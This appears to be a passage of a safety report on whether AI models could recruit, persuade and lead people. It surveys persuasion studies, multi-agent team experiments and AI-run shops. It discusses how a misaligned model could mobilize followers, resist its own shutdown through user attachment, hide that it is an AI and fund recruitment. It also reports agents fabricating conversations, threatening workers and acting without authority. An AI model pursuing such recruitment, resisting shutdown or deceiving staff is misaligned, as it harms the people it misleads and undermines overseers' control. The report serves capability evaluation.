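In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to explain the limit by counting relationships. A leader with *n* subordinates has *n* direct relationships, one with each. The subordinates also have relationships with one another, and Graicunas counted each of these from both sides, which makes *n*(*n* − 1). The leader may also deal with a person differently when others are present. Each subordinate can appear with 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 different sets of colleagues, which adds *n*(2^(*n* − 1) − 1) group relationships. The total is

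*n*(2^*n*/2 + *n* − 1).

This gives 44 relationships for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. Graicunas warned executives to think carefully before adding a fifth.

As a law, this formula has two faults. It counts every possible relationship, whether or not it needs the leader's attention. A supervisor with twelve shelf stackers has 24,708 relationships by this count, but most of them are among people who are just stacking different shelves. The formula also leaves out how long each relationship takes and how much time the leader has, so it gives no reason to think that 100 relationships are manageable and 222 are too many.

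The economist Luis Garicano's theory of hierarchies starts from the leader's time. Workers solve routine problems themselves and pass the harder ones up. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day, a share *u* of these problems reaches the leader, and each takes up a fraction *h* of the leader's day. Each worker then costs the leader *h* × *u* of a day, so the span is

1/(*h* × *u*).

If *h* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.2, each worker takes up a tenth of the leader's day, so the leader can direct ten people. If the workers learn to handle half of the problems they used to pass up, the span doubles to twenty. The span shrinks when the work is new to everyone, as it probably would be in a secret project run by an AI model.

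Real spans vary about as much as this suggests. Harter's *Span of Control*, an analysis for the polling company Gallup, found that American managers had an average of 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. A minority of very large teams raises the average. The median is five or six, and two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten. But 13% have 25 or more, which by Graicunas's count gives each of them over 400 million relationships.

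Managers with large teams have less time for each person, and Fortune (2026) lists coaching and mentoring among the first things they drop. In Gallup's surveys, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged with their work, compared with one in four of the rest. This was true whatever the size of the team. The surveys don't establish that feedback caused the difference, since managers may talk more to people who are already engaged. Harter recommends 15 to 30 minutes a week with each person. At 30 minutes each, a manager who did nothing else in a 40-hour week could talk to only 80 people.

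### What a hundred copies would need

A model can widen its span by dealing with each problem faster, which lowers *h*, and by running as more copies, each with its own time. If one copy can direct ten people, 100 copies can direct 1,000. A human organization with the same span would need 100 supervisors, ten managers above them and one person at the top, and would have to find, pay and keep all 111.

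But the copies can direct 1,000 people as a single group only if they act as one leader. They have to share a memory, so that if a volunteer tells one copy on Monday that a van is broken, another doesn't ask her to drive it on Tuesday. They have to tell followers the same things, because followers talk to one another, and two who have heard different accounts of the group's purpose will start to doubt both accounts. They also have to follow one plan, because otherwise they are leading 100 separate groups of ten.

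A shared memory is easy to store but harder to use. If each of the 1,000 followers exchanges 500 words a day with a copy, every copy would have to read half a million words a day, about five novels, to know what the others know. In practice the copies would probably work from a summary, and one of them would have to decide what went into it. That copy would then face Garicano's limit, because every question that reached it would take some of its time. Adding copies does not remove this limit, though it may be much higher for a model than for a person.

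*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested how well copies of one model work together. Each team had nine agents, all running the same version of Anthropic's Claude. One managed the project and gave each of the other eight part of a program to write. The agents could share files but not their conversation histories. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose.

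A program written by a team of agents usually missed more sepsis patients than one written by a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five versions, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program. The gap was about 35 points with each of two other versions, and only one and five points with the remaining two.

Much of the trouble was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice the patients it would miss and try to fix it. Across the five versions, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole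 program, let it change any part, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

Copies leading a group of people could fail in the same way. If a landowner withdraws permission for the riverbank clean-up and tells the copy in charge of gloves, that copy may keep ordering gloves. Developers should not rely on this weakness, because the remedy took only one appointment and one document, and a model could arrange both for itself. The teams also neglected a safety goal that conflicted with a business goal, which does not show that they were unable to do the work. An earlier study by Shen and colleagues, on which this one builds, found that AI organizations were more effective than individual agents but less aligned.

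Srinivasan and colleagues also found that a model's results on one task did not predict its results on another. When the task was to build a program that recommends news articles, the gap between team and single agent was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other versions. A developer who has tested one copy therefore knows little about how a team of copies will behave.

### Thousands of separate conversations

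Copies of an AI can also influence many people without coordinating. In parallel one-to-one influence, the copies hold separate personal conversations with many people at the same time. Each copy can adapt to its listener, which makes this a good way to change minds. It is less suited to building a group, because people who have heard different arguments may not agree on what they have joined.

Two large studies from 2025 show that conversations with chatbots can change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues' study in *Science* involved nearly 77,000 British participants and more than 700 political topics. In Lin and colleagues' study in *Nature*, chatbots argued for a leading candidate in a national election. The Spokesman-Review reported that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland began supporting that candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

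The participants in such studies have already agreed to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of finding people who hadn't. They first found that support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees was still about five percentage points higher five weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. The effect was the same whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI, so being an AI seems to be little handicap, at least for changing opinions. The researchers then paid for real advertisements inviting people to chat, and divided the cost of each conversation by 0.05 to get the cost of changing one mind.

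| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Social media advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| Ordinary video advertisement | $0.05 | $100 |

Running the chatbot accounted for only about five cents of each conversation. The rest was the cost of getting somebody to talk to it.

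The comparison with video advertising is less favorable to chatbots than it looks. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, but that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot.

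Few people accept the invitation to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the version of the advertisement that offered payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is 0.9%. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a campaign group's AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is also about 0.9%. A partner at another firm told WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that it had sent 2.5 million texts this year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. (Some of those people, he said, talked to the firm's agent for hours.)

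A popular chatbot can try to persuade many people at once because they already talk to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this access could change opinions. They had 3,160 people use a specially built chatbot for four weeks, then secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.36 SD for a single openly persuasive conversation in another group. In a vote on the policy, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

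The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen a subject they expected to offer many openings. Four in ten people never encountered it. Those who did were hardly more persuaded, with an estimated shift of 0.068 SD, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Yet people who had the covert version rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A model that tried to recruit people through its ordinary conversations would have the same difficulty, and a request to do something is harder to slip in than an opinion.

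### From opinions to actions

A model that is good at changing minds may not be equally good at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Across two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model discussed a neutral subject with some of them and tried to persuade the rest to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to the petition's website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

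Versions of the conversation that changed opinions more did not tend to get more people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, and it was not distinguishable from zero in the second experiment either. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. A developer who measured only changes of opinion could therefore choose the wrong instructions for bringing out a model's ability to mobilize people, and so underestimate that ability.

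The model changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it got signatures mostly from people who did. This suggests that a model would have more success finding people who already support something close to its goal than converting people who don't. Few people already support anything close to a plan to cause a catastrophe.

Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and these participants had been paid for their attention. The first experiment also included a more tedious request, which let people click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organization behind the petition. The persuasive conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, but this effect was not statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a model's influence shrinks as the request becomes more tedious.

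The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the experiments with debaters and canvassers five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who had talked to AI about giving to Save the Children were no more likely than others to give again four and a half months later. A leader who needs followers to keep coming back would have to keep talking to them. Copies of a model could do this cheaply, but no study here tested whether repeated conversations keep people acting.

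### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Separate conversations can also produce collective action that the model did not plan. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users objected under the hashtag #keep4o. They described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how the models differ, reports that the protest led OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back temporarily for paying users. OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026.

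The protesters had two main reasons, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Some had built the model into their work, and many had formed an emotional bond with it. These private complaints became a protest largely because OpenAI had taken away the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a later study, sorted the movement's discussions by theme and put 6,262 items, about 11%, under collective action, which included circulating petitions and keeping the issue in public view.

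No model is known to have led this campaign. GPT-4o had talked to its users one at a time. The users found one another, wrote the petitions and chose the hashtag. OpenAI unintentionally did some of an organizer's work by giving thousands of people the same grievance at the same moment, with an obvious target. A test of whether GPT-4o could recruit, plan and direct would have missed the campaign, even though its aim was to keep the model running. One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model that is good at responding to emotions can lead its users to resist its retirement.

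This case falls short of a model mobilizing people for its own purpose. The users wanted to keep something they valued, and most of what they did required little of them. Nothing suggests they would have carried out an unrelated task on GPT-4o's instructions. But a misaligned model that people were fond of would not need much organizing ability to delay its own shutdown, so an argument that a model is unable to do this should not rest on leadership tests alone.

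### How many people would act

A rough calculation with assumed rates shows how many people a model might recruit through parallel conversations. If a model holds 10,000 conversations at a time and each takes 20 minutes, it holds 720,000 in 24 hours. If one person in 1,000 agrees to do a task, 720 agree, and if one in five of those turns up, 144 people act. A human recruiter working eight hours without a break could hold 24 such conversations, so it would take 30,000 recruiters to match the model.

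The least-known rate is the share of people who agree. The table changes only that.

| Share who agree | People who act each day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,440 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 144 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 a week |

The petition experiments would put the agreement rate near the top of the table, but their participants were paid to have the conversation and were asked only for a quick, harmless act. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million people to a study that paid them to use a chatbot, and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100. That is close to the assumed rate, but it counts everyone who ignored the invitation. None of these experiments measured how many strangers would agree to a risky task or one that the model would not explain. The turnout rate is also uncertain, although AI agents have now organized a few real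 events. However, the result would be only five times larger if everyone who agreed turned up, while the agreement rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

The assumed number of conversations is also optimistic. Running 10,000 at once mainly requires computing power, but people also have to take part. At the same rates, the 10,000 replies from the Wisconsin campaign would produce ten people who agreed and two who turned up. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their advertisement to half of all American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations, which the model could complete in a day and a half. A chatbot with its own users would do better, but if it could raise the task in only 3.4% of its 720,000 daily conversations, about five people a day would act.

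Money is another limit. At five cents each, 720,000 conversations cost $36,000, or $250 for each person who acts. With advertising, each conversation costs $3.68, which brings the total to about $2.6 million a day, or $18,400 for each person who acts, and a model with that much money could hire people instead.

The calculation does not include the work of coordinating 144 people who act on the same day. A list is enough if each person has a separate errand, but if they have to work together, the model also has to get them to the right places, settle disagreements and replace anyone who leaves.

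### One copy or all copies together

The danger threshold should apply to the total number of people that all copies running at once could lead, because a harm that needs 300 people is equally possible whether one copy leads them all or thirty copies lead ten each. A threshold for a single copy would let a developer call the model safe on the grounds that no copy could lead more than ten people.

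The way to estimate that total from a test depends on the harm. If the harm needs many people to do small separate things, the developer can measure how often one copy gets a person to act and multiply by the number of conversations the model could realistically hold. The number of conversations needs its own evidence, since the texting campaigns suggest that it depends far more on access to people than on computing power. If the harm needs people to work together, multiplication isn't enough, and the developer has to test a team of copies with a shared memory on a group of followers large enough to need several copies. The testers should give the team a lead copy and a written plan, because Srinivasan and colleagues found large differences between teams with and without them.

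The developer also has to decide how many copies of the model to count. An inability argument has to hold even if the model runs on an unmonitored server, so a limit on the developer's own service is not enough. Copies working for different customers should also count if they could communicate, since a misaligned model might pursue the same aim in all of them.

Testing one copy is still a useful first step, because it takes few resources and the reasons for a failure may show whether adding copies would help. If a copy cannot lead ten people because it runs out of time or loses track of what they have told it, more copies might solve the problem, but not if people find its requests suspicious.

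## Results from AI agents that run businesses and manage staff

Managing a shop can last for years, rather than the few minutes of a laboratory team task. The manager has to remember decisions made months earlier and deal with suppliers who don't reply and staff who don't turn up. Since 2025, the startup Andon Labs has put AI agents, which are models with tools such as email and a bank card, in charge of several small businesses. Most of the evidence on AI agents as managers comes from these trials. Andon Labs tests AI systems for safety, but it also has a product to promote. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the startup released a preview of Pion, an agent designed to run any company, in September 2026.

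### Project Vend

The first of these businesses was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves at its request.

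Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused to order harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to people who pestered it. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

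Claudius also dealt badly with the people who did its physical work. It invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop, but thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

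Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, keep customer records, set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. It also reported to a CEO agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But when Claudius asked to treat customers leniently, the CEO approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Unlike discounts, both give up all the revenue from a sale. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its CEO, which was the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

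Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer delivery times, but were more realistic. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, also helped, apparently because its job was clearly separate from the others'. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. But the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and employees had begun to tire of haggling, so it isn't possible to tell from the trial how much each change contributed.

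Claudius remained easy to fool. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee persuaded it without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the company's actual CEO, and the trial's overseers had to retake control. It also offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine, talked it into giving away all its stock. An infiltrator or the police could easily disrupt a leader that people can talk out of its own position.

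Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from its staff. In June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the office business was going so well that he didn't "actually think humans can do much better". No trial gave a person the same refrigerator and customers, so this is only his opinion.

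### Simulated vending machines

People and models can run the same business in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine whose operator starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times, for up to 2,000 messages. Their human baseline was one person, new to the task, who worked for five hours and finished with $844.05 in cash and stock.

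Only two of the nine models beat that on average, and even the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was erratic. It averaged $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. In that run, it wrongly assumed a delivery had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

One participant is too few to estimate how well people do on this task. If people's results had a standard deviation of $400, for example, a single result of $844 would be compatible with a human average anywhere from about $60 to about $1,630. Claude's average would still be above that range, but o3-mini, the other model that beat the participant, averaged only $907 and might be no better than an ordinary person. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be more consistent than models, which is plausible but can't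 be checked with one participant. The participant also got through only 67 simulated days, while Claude kept selling for 102 days on average.

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The research group Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much. That figure is an estimate of what a very good player could earn, and this version has no human baseline for ordinary managers or anyone else. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000, but the rate could change.

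*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger business. The agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices and other places for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The simulated customers behave roughly like the real ones in sales records from 99 machines. Stock takes three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers compared the models with a simple program that applies standard stock-control formulas to recent sales, rather than with people.

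| Simulation | Who ran the business | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 |
| | o3-mini | $907 |
| | One person | $844 |
| | GPT-4o | $335 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| AutoVend | GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 yuan |
| | Stock-control program | 210,970 yuan |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 yuan |
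| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 yuan |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 yuan |
| | Kimi K3 | 91,520 yuan |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs. All the agents made money, but they struggled to learn from their mistakes. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, tried to send out more units of a product than the warehouse had left, corrected itself, and then made exactly the same requests five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, although Shi and colleagues caution that conditions had also changed.

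These simulations test planning and some negotiation. They have no employees, and whoever refills the machines follows every instruction exactly. They do help show whether a model could earn enough to hire people. GPT-6 Astra's profit of about $15,000 a year from one machine would not cover the wages of one full-time shop assistant in San Francisco, but a model could run several machines.

### Andon Market

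In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of it. The company gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to start a business there and run it profitably. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates by email and telephone.

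Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. On the opening weekend, a mistake in its staff schedule meant it had to look for last-minute cover. Thirteen days after the opening, its post *On Running a Real Business* described ordering tinned seafood and changing employees' schedules without asking anyone. When the checkout software broke, Luna turned to "the Board". It claimed that revenue was growing, but expected the novelty of an AI shopkeeper to wear off.

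A reporter from the local news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, visited the shop on a sunny weekday in September and at first found no other customers. The reporter had to order a can of Olipop, a soda, from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. After five months, about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the model. Luna's judgment can't be blamed for the whole loss, since a human manager would have needed a salary too. But Luna chose the stock, and few people seemed to want it.

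Luna's handling of one employee is the most detailed evidence so far on how an AI agent deals with staff. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs intervened. The lab told Luna to search its memory for the policy and then judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. According to SFGate, the employee had also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to the shop's card.

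Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. News outlets nevertheless headlined the case as the first time an AI had fired a person. In the skeptical local report *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. Most of the details of the dismissal come from the lab, but they are probably not pure advertising, because they reflect poorly on Luna.

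The clerk Felix Carson described working under Luna to *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. Luna keeps track of deliveries and writes to suppliers, while Carson and his coworkers do the physical work. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because that would leave the shop floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, with an AI that has a checklist. But he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff need time off. Other workers, quoted in ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), an Israeli news report on the dismissal, called working under an AI agent nauseating.

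By December, Andon Labs had given Luna a newer model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the shop's screen with the label "Claude Fable 5.2" and the sum $26,247.21. It is unclear from the caption whether this sum is the money left, the total sales or something else, so it can't be used to judge whether the newer model has done better.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona the lease, a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on the café after two weeks, which is too soon to judge it, particularly as people may visit out of curiosity. Luna's favourable assessment of its sales also came early, after 13 days.

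### AI job interviewers

There is no comparable shop with a human manager to measure Andon Market against, so we can't tell how well a person would have run it. Hiring is the only part of a manager's job for which researchers have run a large comparison between AI and people at work. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment company that was filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter then decided whether to make an offer, based on the interview and the applicant's score on a standard test.

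Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after 30 days than those interviewed by a person. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI.

The 17% rise in the number of recruits still employed after a month comes almost entirely from the 18% rise in the number who started. The share of starters who stayed hardly changed (1.17/1.18 is about 0.99), so the 17% figure is little evidence that the AI helped the company keep its staff. This is still a good result, because if the AI had merely made weak applicants look better, one would expect more of the extra recruits to leave or lose their jobs in the first month.

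Jabarian and Henkel's transcripts suggest that the AI succeeded because it drew out more of the information that matters for hiring. In the facilitation experiments with hidden facts, GPT-4o likewise drew more information from group members than untrained people did. Patient, consistent questioning helps in both tasks, and an AI agent can still ask applicants the same questions after a thousand interviews.

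The interview is only a small part of recruiting, though. The applicants had come to the company looking for work, the company offered them a wage and an ordinary job, and a human decided whom to hire. So the AI did not have to find applicants, give them a reason to join or judge whether they could be trusted.

### Where agents match or trail an ordinary manager

An AI agent can interview job applicants as well as human recruiters do, and perhaps slightly better. There is less evidence on the rest of hiring. Luna advertised jobs, chose employees and opened its shop with a staff, as any new shop manager has to do. One employee turned out to be unreliable, but human managers also make such hires, and Luna hired too few people to tell whether it chooses worse than they do.

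Planning is harder to judge because the result depends on what the agents are compared with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than the one person who tried Vending-Bench, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat a sensible stock-control program by 47%. Both results suggest that a good model can plan a simple business about as well as an ordinary person, at least when all the work is done through software. In real shops, the agents made mistakes that few experienced managers would make, such as selling below cost and forgetting to staff the opening weekend. These mistakes suggest that the agents were worse than ordinary managers at planning in real shops, though the best current models might not be.

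Luna was clearly worse than a competent human supervisor at directing staff. It could track deliveries and write to many suppliers at once, but it missed things a person in the room would have seen, and its staff had learned which instructions to ignore. It also needed outside help to deal with an employee who was late for three shifts out of four, which a competent supervisor would have handled alone. Researchers have estimated how much grocery managers affect sales, but these observations don't provide a similar estimate for Luna. It would take many shops, some with human managers, to find out how much Luna adds to or subtracts from what its staff would do on their own.

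Nobody has measured retention under an AI manager. Carson, whom Luna hired before the opening, still worked there in September and spoke well of his time off. But his pay was guaranteed, and other workers disliked the arrangement. The interview experiment followed people for only 30 days, and the AI that interviewed them did not manage them.

Some of these failures may also reflect the agents' goals rather than their abilities. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends. Luna wrote that it would not dismiss anyone lightly, and its months of warnings may have been partly due to kindness as well as forgetfulness. An inability argument has to hold for a misaligned model, which might be less generous. A developer should therefore not count kindness as a lack of ability, just as it would not count a model's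 refusal to build a weapon as proof that it could not build one.

### What the lab and the staff contributed

Luna led its employees partly through the formal authority of Andon Labs, the company that signed the lease and supplied the money. Andon Labs formally employs every worker, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. The employees also know that they can appeal to people. Carson's willingness to work for Luna is therefore weak evidence that he would follow an AI without a company behind it.

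A misaligned model could buy some of this support. If it could open a bank account and register a company, or persuade someone to do so, it could offer wages and an ordinary contract too. It might also hide that the manager was an AI, as Luna sometimes did with applicants. It would have more trouble replacing the people who rescued the business whenever something went badly wrong, such as the overseers who removed the false CEO from Project Vend.

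The reminder about the attendance policy is a different kind of help because it would be easy to automate. A scheduled instruction to reread the shop's policies every Monday might have been enough. Luna's judgment was reasonable once it had the policy in front of it, so the weakness was in its memory. Anthropic found something similar with Claudius, which did much better when it had to follow a checklist. The failure shows how Luna performed with the tools it had, but it is much weaker evidence of the most that the model could do. A developer who cited it as proof of inability would be ignoring *u*, the ability that a test fails to bring out.

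Help from people, by contrast, makes the measured performance *m* overstate what the model did by itself. Whenever Carson sensibly ignored Luna or the lab corrected it, the shop ran better than it would have under Luna alone, so *m* includes some human management. To separate the model's contribution from the human one, testers would have to log every intervention, then repeat the trial without the interventions or with software in their place. Competent staff would still fill gaps on the shop floor in the repeated trial. A developer should not remove those staff, because a model that recruits people for its own purposes will also try to find competent ones.

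Another reason for caution is that the models in these trials were much weaker than the best models of December 2026. Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop that lost money in 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 was running Andon Market when the employee who was late lost the job. Luna's screen now shows Fable 5.2, but nobody has published results for it as a manager, and neither it nor GPT-6.2 Astra was in the top ten of Vending-Bench 2 in late September. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. However, doing a research group's tasks is different from managing its staff, and some people are better at managing.

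## Results from AI agents that recruit volunteers and paid strangers

Andon Labs pays Luna's employees, so they have a reason to turn up whoever their manager is. Volunteers can stay at home, so a project that depends on them tests whether an agent can recruit people as well as direct them. Most of the public evidence on how well AI agents recruit volunteers comes from the AI Village, a group of agents that have pursued shared goals in public since April 2025.

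### How the Village works

AI Digest, a research initiative of the nonprofit Sage, runs the AI Village with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own computer with internet access and an email account, and shares a group chat with the others. The staff usually set a new goal each Monday and then largely leave the agents alone, sending perhaps one to four messages of guidance over the rest of the week.

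A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent writes notes for itself after every 40 actions and shortens them when they get too long. If an agent leaves its Twitter account out of its notes, it may never post from it again.

The agents' contact with people has become more restricted. Until August 2025, anyone watching could write in the group chat. The agents could also email strangers. One email thanked a programmer for his contributions to computing, and the software developer Simon Willison described the programmer's rage at receiving it. Agents now need staff approval to contact anyone who has not written to them first, and staff approve only messages that should be of substantial value to the recipient.

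The staff also checked whether their set-up holds the agents back. They ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This is some evidence that *u* is small, but Binksmith expects software built for a specific kind of task to perform better at it. Nobody has built such software for recruiting volunteers in the Village.

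Claude models write the Village's daily summaries, which carry a warning that they may contain errors. Staff have written accounts of the main 2025 projects and of a second charity drive in 2026. But the project's blog, AI Village (2026), has no post up to July about the park clean-up or the San Francisco event of June 2026, so the details of those two come from the AI-written summaries.

### Two charity drives

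The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. Over 30 days, working about two hours a day, four agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. OpenAI's o1 was building a reputation on Reddit when the site suspended it for being a bot. The agents spent so much time writing documents and progress trackers that the staff had to urge them to do something else.

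Spectators in the chat both helped and distracted the agents. One pointed out that Claude had made up the email address it was trying to send a thank-you note to. Others asked for travel itineraries or got the agents to watch cat videos. The spectators were also the main donors, according to *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026). *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some of them gave out of pity. The agents' own post on that forum had zero upvotes at the end of the month.

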